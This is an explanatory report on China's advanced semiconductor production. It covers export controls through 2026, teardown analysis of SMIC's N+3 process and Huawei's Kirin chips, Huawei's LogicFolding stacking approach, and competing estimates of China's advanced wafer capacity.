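# China's advanced chip factories and their effect on global hardware competition

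## How advanced chips are made, and who makes them

China is spending heavily to make advanced semiconductors at home, especially the processors and memory that AI systems run on. The effort goes back at least to Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan published in 2015 to move the country out of low-end manufacturing. Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have tried to slow it with export controls, which ban or require licenses for sales of chips, machines, software or parts to named buyers or countries. Chinese factories now make AI processors despite the controls, but with older machines than their rivals in Taiwan and South Korea use.

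The effect of this new capacity on the rest of the world is disputed. It may lower prices by giving buyers more choice of sellers. It may also split the world market into two, each with its own suppliers and standards. In Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, the economist Samirul Ariff Othman expects both, with stronger competition inside each bloc and a less efficient world economy. Judging such claims takes some knowledge of how chips are made, because the work passes through many firms in several countries and a government can interrupt it at more than one point.

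### From design to server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, sells the Ascend series. Its flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, is a convenient example to follow through production.

Chipmaking begins with design. Engineers decide what the processor must do, turn those requirements into an abstract model of the circuit, and use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. Early on, the factory supplies a process design kit, a package of technical data for one of its manufacturing processes, and the engineers design to fit that process. A designer who loses a manufacturer therefore cannot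 simply take the finished layout elsewhere and has to redo much of the physical design.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, which factories sell under a name such as "7 nm". The name no longer matches any measured length on the chip.

Huawei gives the layout of the Ascend 950 to SMIC, a Chinese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). The layout is used to make photomasks, plates that carry the pattern of each layer and work like stencils. The foundry builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines deposit a film of insulator, conductor or semiconductor, cover it with a light-sensitive chemical, and shine ultraviolet light through the mask. Developing the chemical opens gaps in it. Etching tools then remove the material under the gaps, and the foundry washes off the remaining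 coating. Other machines implant impurities that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, or polish the surface flat for the next layer. The foundry builds the transistors first, then the metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and inspection tools check the wafer along the way because an undetected fault wastes all the work that follows it.

Lithography, the printing step, largely determines how fine a chip's pattern can be. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines print with 193 nm light, and the better ones hold a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light, which prints finer patterns in fewer steps. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC therefore builds its finest layers through several rounds of DUV patterning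 (multi-patterning), which takes more time and introduces errors.

The finished wafer goes to a packaging plant, which cuts it into rectangular pieces, or dies, and tests them. The share that work, called the yield, depends strongly on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer at a density of D per square centimetre, the expected yield of a die with area A is roughly e^(−DA). With an illustrative D of 0.2, a 400 mm² die would yield about 45%, and a 665 mm² die about 26%. Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI, a research group that studies computing hardware, thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to protect yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's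 new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography tools at only about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Such figures are only a rough guide without the die size.

A logic die does the arithmetic but needs a constant supply of data from memory. Computers usually use DRAM as their working memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, connected vertically through the silicon, that sits right beside the logic die so that data can move between them quickly. Two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 share the same compute die but differ in memory bandwidth. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory, which is enough for the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt all at once. Producing the answer piece by piece requires more bandwidth, because the chip must read the model's weights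 (the numbers learned in training) over and over. For this work Huawei has the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR does without HBM because Huawei could not get enough of it.

Advanced packaging joins the parts into one working unit. The most popular method for accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis*, the active dies sit on an interposer, a piece of silicon that contains the wires between them, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects the whole to a circuit board. Packaging also lets designers get around the size limit of a single logic die, which is roughly 850 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell processor, for example, combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. Larger packages are riskier, because one packaging failure can ruin a whole set of working dies.

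An accelerator needs logic wafers, HBM and packaging capacity, and a shortage of any one holds up the finished product. The inputs also have to arrive well before the sale. In its supply chain model, Epoch AI allows 12 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging and HBM.

After final tests, some at extreme temperatures and voltages, the processor goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a data-centre rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 processors closely enough to work as a single system. Huawei's individual chips are weaker, so it connects more of them, with 384 across 16 racks in its CloudMatrix 384.

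### The companies

| Work | Main firms outside China | Main firms in China |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI processors | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX, Moore Threads |
| Making logic chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| Making DRAM | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron | CXMT |
| Making NAND flash (storage) | Samsung, SK hynix, Kioxia, Micron | YMTC |
| Lithography machines | ASML, Nikon | SMEE |
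| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | SiCarrier and others |

Most companies that design logic chips, including Apple and Nvidia, own no factories and depend on foundries. TSMC earned 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and SMIC with 5.4%, according to figures from the market researcher TrendForce cited in *Vzestup čipů z Číny* (2026), from the Czech site Cnews.cz. Samsung also makes processors of its own design and earns far more from memory than from its foundry. Intel has long manufactured its own processors, but it now buys some of its production from TSMC while trying to win foundry customers itself.

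SMIC is approaching second place more because Samsung's share of foundry revenue has fallen than because its own has risen. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung's share was 7.1% and SMIC's was 5.2%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The gap then shrank by 1.4 percentage points in half a year, and 1.2 points of that came from Samsung's fall. These shares do not show who makes advanced chips, because they combine revenue from new and very old processes.

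SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips as of March 2026, according to Reuters reporting in Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry group, was preparing to make them too. Its affiliate Huali Microelectronics (HLMC) has been developing a 7 nm process with help from SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, at a Shanghai plant listed as a 28 and 22 nm facility. HLMC planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month, and Huawei intended to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. All of this comes from unnamed sources, as is common in reporting on advanced chip production in China.

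Huawei is the largest Chinese chip designer and is involved in several other parts of the supply chain. Beijing also supports smaller rivals to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* names Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads.

Chinese firms hold larger shares of the world market in memory than in foundry work. CXMT, a Hefei company founded in 2016, took 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). That made it fourth in the world. YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. It shipped 14% of the world's supply in the second quarter, the third-largest amount, but ranked only fifth by revenue because nearly all of its output goes into cheaper consumer products, according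 to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* (2026). No Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), although CXMT has reportedly begun early runs of HBM3E, a recent generation. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not disclose who makes it.

All these factories buy their machines from a small group of suppliers. ASML makes all of the world's EUV lithography machines and most of its DUV ones, and Nikon of Japan competes with it in DUV. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell tools that deposit and etch the layers, and the American firm KLA specialises in inspection. These companies also supply parts and repairs for the machines they sell, so their governments can restrict the servicing of machines already in Chinese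 factories as well as new sales.

### The export controls, 2019 to 2026

American export controls take two main forms. The Entity List names foreign organisations, and suppliers need a licence to ship them goods under American jurisdiction. Other rules restrict types of product, regardless of who in China is buying. Both can bind companies outside the United States, because the US government claims authority over many foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls.

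- 2019: The United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Under heavy American pressure the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, as IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) recounts.
- 2020: SMIC joined the Entity List, by the dating in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.
- October 2022: BIS restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, to computers containing them, and to the means of making such chips. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives the date as 7 October. YMTC went onto the Entity List in December.
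- 2023: BIS tightened its rules on both chips and tools in October. The Netherlands extended its own restrictions from EUV to the best DUV machines.
- December 2024: BIS brought HBM under control, along with further tools and software, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, as Mondaq's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) summarises.
- September 2025: BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which would extend Entity List restrictions to any company that listed firms own by half or more. After a trade truce with China it suspended the rule in November, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).
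- January 2026: In a partial loosening, BIS began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, case by case. It had previously presumed refusal. Beijing restricted imports of the chip from its own side. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related processors to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports.
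- April 2026: The Commerce Department wrote to several toolmakers ordering them to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong plants.
- November 2026: A new rule, in force since the 19th, reached computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies remote access above a set threshold. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions. It formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced.
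- December 2026: Congressional leaders agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The MATCH Act would restrict most of the DUV machines that China can still buy. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class processors for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. None of the three was law in early December.

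## What a Chinese "5-nanometre" chip is

Huawei's Mate 80 phones went on sale in late 2025 with a new processor, the Kirin 9030, but Huawei did not disclose its process node. SMIC makes the chip on a process called N+3. Huawei Central's *China brings 5nm chips to commercial use* calls it a 5 nm chip, while heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* calls it an improved 7 nm chip. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for clients, found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025). But a week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching 5 nm class. SMIC has published no roadmap that would settle the question, so the best evidence comes from examining the chip.

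### What to measure instead of the name

Node names once referred roughly to the length of a transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. On N+3, the gates are 57 nm apart and the finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm. None of the distances that determine how densely the transistors are packed is close to 5 or 7 nm. Foundries also choose their own names for revised processes. TSMC's "6 nm" process, N6, for example, is a reworked version of its "7 nm" one.

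Engineers compare processes by pitch, the distance from the start of one feature to the start of the next. Designers build logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits placed in rows of fixed height. The two measurements that matter most for logic are the gate pitch, which is the spacing between gates along a row, and the cell height, which is the height of the row. Multiplying them gives the area of a small rectangle that can hold at most two transistors, one of each electrical polarity.

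Real cells hold fewer than two per rectangle, because some space goes on separating one cell from the next. The usual formula for transistor density, named after the Intel engineer Mark Bohr, allows for this by averaging over two common cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND gate computes a simple function of two inputs, and a flip-flop stores one bit between ticks of the chip's clock. The mix of 60% NAND gates and 40% flip-flops is meant to resemble ordinary logic. A NAND gate has four transistors and typically takes up three rectangles, so it averages 1.33 transistors per rectangle. The flip-flop is slightly denser, at about 1.68. The weighted average is 1.47.

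### The two teardowns

TechInsights published the first report on 8 December 2025. It measured the structures in a Kirin 9030 from a Mate 80 Pro Max and identified the process as N+3, a scaled-down version of N+2, SMIC's previous 7 nm process. TechInsights sells the detailed figures to subscribers. Its public finding is mainly that N+3 is ahead of N+2 but well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

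Ahmad and Wagner (2026) published the numbers in June 2026 in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, which describes the first chip examined at a new teardown laboratory at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They photographed the die to find its functional blocks, then cut thin slices through it in two perpendicular directions and imaged them with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same to a MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. The G99 is a good comparison because TSMC could use any machine it wanted for N6, including EUV, while SMIC had to reach a similar result without EUV.

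Ahmad and Wagner found a gate pitch of 57 nm on both chips. The cells are 228 nm high on N+3 and 240 nm on N6. On N+3, a rectangle one gate pitch wide and one cell high covers 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm², so about 77 million of them fit into a square millimetre. At 1.47 transistors per rectangle, the density is 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), compared with 107.7 on N6. SMIC's 5% advantage comes entirely from its shorter cells.

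The same arithmetic gives the gain over N+2, which had a gate pitch of 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm:

(63 × 252) ÷ (57 × 228) = 15,876 ÷ 12,996 ≈ 1.22

So N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2, and a circuit moved to it unchanged should take up 18% less area. Die photographs show that a block of cache memory of the same capacity did shrink by 18% between the Kirin 9020, which is made on N+2, and the 9030. One type of processor core, which Huawei barely changed between the two chips, shrank by about 22%, probably partly because its layout was tidier. Huawei used the freed space for more cores and larger caches, so the die stayed at about 140 mm².

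SMIC got part of this gain from cell design. The wire that controls a gate lands off to one side of the transistor in an ordinary cell, but directly on top of it on N+3. This saves height, and N6 does not use this design. SMIC also uses only two fins per transistor. Fins are the thin upright walls of silicon that carry the current, and early processes with fins had three or four. Fewer fins make the cell shorter but let less current through, so the transistor drives its wires more weakly. TSMC offers N6 customers both small two-fin cells and larger, faster three-fin ones, but Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin.

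They took their measurements from a handful of cuts, and they warn against relying on the exact size of the smallest features. If the gate pitch of N+3 were 60 nm instead of 57, its density advantage over N6 would disappear. They estimate that TSMC's N5, the process used for the last Kirin flagship that Huawei could order from Taiwan in 2020, holds around 138 MTr/mm². N+3 falls about 18% short of that, so on density the Kirin 9030 is best described as a 6 nm chip.

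### How SMIC prints lines that its machines cannot print

The finest pitch a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The theoretical limit is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. For the best DUV machines, that is 193 nm ÷ (2 × 1.35), or about 71 nm, and factories stay somewhat above it. Several of the middle wiring layers in the Kirin 9030 have a pitch of 80 to 82 nm, which is about the practical limit for a single exposure.

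The layers below them are finer. To make those, a foundry prints lines that are too far apart and then multiplies them. Double patterning goes like this:

1. Print lines at a pitch of 80 nm in a material that will later be thrown away.
2. Coat everything with a thin, even film.
3. Etch straight down. The film disappears from the tops of the lines and the floor between them but survives on their sides.
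4. Dissolve the original lines. Each one leaves behind the two thin walls of film that stood against it, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
5. Etch the pattern of the walls into the layer underneath.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first set of walls as the starting lines, which divides the original pitch by four. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that SMIC makes the fins of N+3 this way, starting from printed lines 128 nm apart to reach a pitch of 32 nm. The lowest wiring layer, M0, also appears to need quadruple patterning, since its 32.5 nm pitch is too fine for double patterning. The next two layers up have pitches of 38 and 40 nm, about the finest double patterning can make. The finest wires on TSMC's N6 have a pitch of about 40 nm, so double patterning is enough for its wiring.

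The most direct effect is that each wafer needs more machine time. Every round means another film to deposit, another etch, and more cleaning and inspection. The process also produces only long parallel lines, and a circuit needs gaps in them, so the foundry has to cut the lines with more masks and exposures. All these steps occupy tools that could be processing other wafers, so the same factory makes fewer chips.

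Accuracy suffers too. Each cutting mask has to line up to within a few nanometres with a pattern already on the wafer, and the errors of successive steps add up. The thickness of the deposited film sets the spacing of the final lines, so slight differences between the first and second film leave lines of uneven width. In the Kirin, for example, the M0 wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide. Its M0 trenches also narrow more towards the bottom than those of the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute mostly to the tight pitch. Some narrowing is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes.

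Added manufacturing steps can also lower yield, the share of dies that work. If each added step ruined only 0.5% of the dies, twenty more steps would ruin almost 10%. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges" on N+3, mainly from the tightly spaced metal layers. This is an engineer's inference from the chip's structure. A teardown cannot measure yield, because the analysts only see chips that worked.

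### Has SMIC passed Intel?

Intel's 18A is the newest American process. The finest wires in Panther Lake, the first laptop processor to use it, have a pitch of 36 nm. SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch is about 10% tighter, and the claim that SMIC has overtaken Intel rests entirely on this difference. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* also mentions that SMIC lags on density. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* misreports the 10% tighter pitch as a 10% higher transistor density.

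M0 consists of short wires inside a single cell. The density of a whole chip depends at least as much on the cell height, the gate pitch and the layers above M0, which carry signals between cells. On most chips, power wires share the front of the wafer with the signal wires and crowd them. Intel's 18A process delivers power through the back, which leaves more room for signal wires at the front, so Intel can space those wires further apart and still fit everything in. The process supports an M0 pitch of 32 nm, but Intel chose 36 nm for Panther Lake because the chip relied heavily on larger, faster cells.

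Measured by the Bohr formula, SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the high-density version of Intel's 18A, which reaches roughly 183 MTr/mm². Intel's larger cells, at about 164, are also denser than N+3. SMIC's narrow wires are a sign of how hard it has to work for its density, because a foundry with EUV or backside power has less reason to use quadruple patterning at that layer.

### Performance per watt

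Density measures how many transistors fit in a given area, but not how fast they switch or how much power they use, and the Kirin 9030 does much worse on speed and power. Ahmad and Wagner compared its fastest core with the low-power cores that Apple puts in its phones for background work. The Apple core was 20% faster on integer arithmetic and drew 1 W, while Huawei's drew 4.5 W, so the Apple core did 5.4 times as much work per watt.

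SMIC's manufacturing explains only part of this difference, since the two companies also design their cores differently. Apple's M1, which TSMC made on its 5 nm process in 2020, helps separate the causes. Its large core draws about the same 4.5 W as Huawei's best core and is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, although a denser process makes room for a more elaborate core. The remaining 16% or so comes from a faster clock at the same power, probably thanks mostly to the process. The fast core in Apple's current M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's.

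The gains over the Kirin 9020 were uneven as well. The smallest cores became 45% more efficient at integer work. The middle cores became faster, but their power use rose more than their speed, so their integer efficiency fell 7%. Neither type could hold its rated top frequency in testing, which suggests that heat, power or stability was limiting the chip. The graphics processor improved most, by 70 to 79% in two benchmarks, but current rivals are still about 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

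Ahmad and Wagner did not compare the same core design on N+3 and N6, which would be the proper test of the process. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that SMIC can match the density of N6, but that a phone chip made on N+3 performs like a flagship chip from about three years earlier and uses far more power than a new flagship chip.

### The next steps: N+4 and N+5

SMIC has not published specifications for a successor. Ahmad and Wagner estimated what one could look like by identifying which dimensions could still shrink and which techniques known from other foundries SMIC has not yet used.

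| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (MTr/mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | about 93 | Calculated from the pitches |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 107.7 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113.4 | Teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 54 | 198 | 137.8 | Estimate |
| SMIC N+5 | 53 | 170 | 163.6 | Estimate |

For N+4, SMIC would mostly have to make the cells shorter. N+3 fits five M0 wires between the power lines at the top and bottom of a cell, and dropping to four would save about 15% of the height. The two kinds of transistor in the cell would also have to move closer together, as they did on Intel 4 and TSMC's 3 nm processes. The wires that run between cells would then need a pitch of about 35 nm, which means quadruple patterning for one or possibly two more layers. Each change is plausible on its own, but together they make N+4 a harder step than N+3 was, with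 less tolerance for error.

The result would be about as dense as TSMC's N5, so N+4 would be the first SMIC process dense enough to be called "5 nm". Epoch AI likewise expects a gain of around 20% over N+3, and thinks Huawei's first AI accelerator made with the process will probably be the Ascend 970, in late 2028.

N+5 would take a bigger change, moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. SMIC would have to thin the wafer until it could reach the transistors from behind, then align the new wiring with structures on the other side. Some of the front wiring could then be spaced slightly further apart, even as the cell height fell to 170 nm. The density would be close to that of Intel's larger 18A cells, but production would cost much more. Ahmad and Wagner see little point in shrinking further with DUV. They give no dates, and their estimate does not show that SMIC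 could make chips with either process at a useful yield.

### LogicFolding: more transistors without smaller ones

Huawei's answer to this limit is to build upwards. Tingbo He, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, argued in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (May 2026) that the industry should judge progress by delay, written as τ (tau), instead of transistor size. Under "tau scaling", anything that shortens the time a signal or a piece of data spends in transit counts as progress, whether inside a transistor, along a wire or between two servers.

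Wires are a large part of the problem. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay along a plain wire grows with the square of the length. Designers break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which take up space and use power. LogicFolding, the part of the plan that concerns chips, divides a circuit between two dies joined face to face, so a signal that would have crossed the die sideways can take a short vertical path instead. On one representative core, according to the paper, wires became about 30% shorter and the number of buffers in the clock network fell by more than half.

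The two dies connect through hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on one die fuse with pads on the other without solder. In Huawei's first folded chip the pads have a pitch of 1.5 micrometres, which allows some 440,000 connections per square millimetre. A layer has 113 million transistors in the same area, so there is about one vertical connection for every 250 transistors. Huawei therefore folded only selected critical paths, the slowest routes through the circuit, which limit the speed of the whole chip.

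This chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 7 September 2026. Tingbo He's paper puts its density at 238 MTr/mm², up 55% from 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro on the same node, and Caixin Global (2026) relays the claim that this matches Intel's 18A. The teardown, however, found 113.4 for the older chip, not 155. (Another figure in circulation, in 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, gives the increase as 28%, which fits neither baseline.)

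Most of the puzzle lies in the formula. Huawei calculates density as 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height). This assumes that every rectangle holds its maximum of two transistors, with nothing lost between cells. With the teardown's own measurements it gives 2 ÷ (57 × 228), or about 154, so the two sides agree about the physical chip. They differ only in whether to count 2 transistors per rectangle or 1.47. Dividing a Huawei figure by 1.36 converts it to the Bohr scale:

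| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | On the Bohr scale | Layers of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | One |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | Two, partly folded |
| 2030 (planned) | 292 | 215 | Two, more fully folded (Epoch AI's reading) |
| 2031 (planned) | 400 | 295 | Not stated, perhaps three |

The conversion also explains why Ahmad and Wagner give 215 and 295 for the last two years of Huawei's roadmap while Epoch AI gives 292 and 400 for the same plan.

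The second and more important difference is that, from 2026 on, Huawei adds up the transistors in both dies but divides by the area of only one. Two complete layers of N+3 would score about 310 by this method without any improvement in the process, well above the Kirin 9050 Pro's 238. Huawei's density has fallen from 155 to 119 when measured over all the silicon SMIC has to process.

Stacking does not make a denser node, because the transistors stay the same size. It also means SMIC has to print, etch and inspect two dies where it used to make one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* describes die photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, which show that each of the Kirin 9050 Pro's two dies measures 120.65 mm². Compared with the Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm², the chip takes up 14% less room in the phone but uses 72% more silicon, at a time when Huawei's foundry is short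 of advanced wafers.

The photographs also raise a question about how much logic Huawei has folded. One die carries the computing logic and the other mostly holds cache and input-output circuits, as Downing (2026) also notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate layer for years. Huawei claims that splitting a single block of logic across two layers is new. If it does this only along a few critical paths, the first product is closer to AMD's approach than the name LogicFolding suggests. Die photographs cannot settle this because they show large blocks, not the routes of individual signals.

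Even so, transistor count per footprint is still a useful measure. By that measure the 18A comparison nearly holds, with 175 on the Bohr scale against about 183, although Intel needs only one layer of transistors. Shorter wires also bring benefits however density is counted. Huawei reports that the fastest core now runs at 3.1 GHz, up from 2.75. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) lists the power savings Huawei reports at equal performance, which are 41% for that core, 58% for the graphics processor and 66% for the processor that runs AI models.

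These are the company's own measurements, and folding cannot explain all of the gains. Huawei also doubled the number of computing units in the graphics processor, and a wider processor can do the same work at a lower, more efficient clock speed. The fast core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V, according to TechSoda. The power a chip uses for switching rises with the square of the voltage, so this change alone would cut that power by about a third. Shorter wires may well have made the lower voltage possible, because a circuit with time to spare can run at a lower voltage and still finish each cycle. But a redesigned core could have the same effect, and outside testers would need to separate the two.

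Huawei plans to raise the clock speed of its phone chips to 4 GHz by 2029. As of July 2026, it had working silicon only for the 2026 and 2027 models. It promises density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process for 2031, but KrASIA's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law* rightly points out that this does not mean a 1.4 nm process. Other companies can stack dies too, and they start with denser ones. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting layers to AMD's MI450X, an accelerator that stacks a TSMC 2 nm die on a 3 nm one. By that count, the MI450X reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, while Huawei's plan reaches 295 million in 2031.

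Huawei does not plan to fold an Ascend chip, its AI accelerator, until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Folding is harder for accelerators than for phone processors. A phone processor is small and draws perhaps 10 W, while an accelerator die can be several times larger and give off hundreds of watts. Some of that heat would have to escape through a second layer of working silicon. A defect in either die can also spoil the pair, and large dies have more defects. Until the Ascend 990, any increase in the computing power of Huawei's AI chips has to come from N+3 and N+4, larger dies and more dies in each package.

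## What capacity means: from wafers to finished AI processors

Until Huawei can fold its AI chips, more computing power takes more silicon, and more memory and packaging with it. "Capacity" can refer to any of the three. Foundries usually give it in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a factory begins to process. An AI company buys finished processors, and the scarcest input decides how many of those there are. Roughly, monthly output is the smallest of three numbers:

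- wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per processor
- working memory stacks ÷ stacks per processor
- processors that the packaging plants can assemble

A country can therefore double its wafer capacity and make no more AI processors than before.

### Advanced wafers per month

Published figures for China's advanced wafer output differ by more than a factor of two. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put output at less than 20,000 wafers a month, according to ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). Five months earlier, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had forecast that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 by the end of 2025, an estimate it called conservative, with 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A client note from the bank UBS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge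 chip output by 5x in two years*, gives different figures.

| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | Under 20,000 in early 2026 | Output of 7 nm-class and 5 nm-class chips in China |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 (end of 2025), 60,000 (2026), 80,000 (2027) | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, without Huawei's own plants |
| UBS | 30,000–50,000 (2025), 50,000–60,000 or more (2026) | "Advanced" factories, probably 28 nm and below |
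| Nikkei (target) | 100,000 within one to two years | 7 nm and 5 nm class, at SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei-linked firms |
| UBS (target) | 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 | The same wide category as its estimates |
| Nikkei (target) | A further 500,000 by 2030 | Advanced capacity, on top of the 100,000 |

Nikkei and SemiAnalysis may differ partly because one counts output and the other counts capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines early but still lacked the supporting equipment, so some of them might not form production lines in 2026. An outside analyst who tracks machine purchases could easily count such a line too soon. But this can hardly explain the whole difference. If SMIC had 45,000 wafers of working capacity and China produced fewer than 20,000, more than half of SMIC's most wanted lines would be idle. SMIC used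 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). Nikkei and SemiAnalysis probably just disagree about how much SMIC can make.

It is unclear whether the UBS figures measure total capacity or the capacity added each year. Tom's Hardware treats 30,000 to 50,000 as China's existing capacity at 28 nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines must process far fewer wafers than that. But the UBS note describes the "combined capacity expansion of multiple 'advanced' fabs", which could just as well mean the capacity added in a year. The bank's target of 150,000 for 2027 fits this second reading better. If 50,000 to 60,000 were the total for 2026, the factories would have to almost triple it in a year. If they add that much in 2026, after adding 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, a similar addition in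 2027 would bring the total to about 150,000. In that case, the UBS figures can't be used to infer an upper limit on SMIC's 7 nm output.

Retellings have also understated the target for 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives it as 500,000 wafers a month, while Nikkei's sources spoke of 500,000 in addition to the first 100,000. For comparison, SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.9 million 200 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026, counting all its products, old and new. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so that equals about 430,000 300 mm wafers a month. The 2030 plan would add more advanced capacity than that in about four years.

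The nearer target of 100,000 wafers a month is less far-fetched but still hard to reach. Zhao expected SMIC to add capacity for around 40,000 wafers a month during 2026 across all its processes. At that pace, SMIC would need two years to grow from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000, even if all the new capacity were for advanced chips, and much of it is probably for older ones. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants would have to supply the rest. Two of these, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are still building pilot lines.

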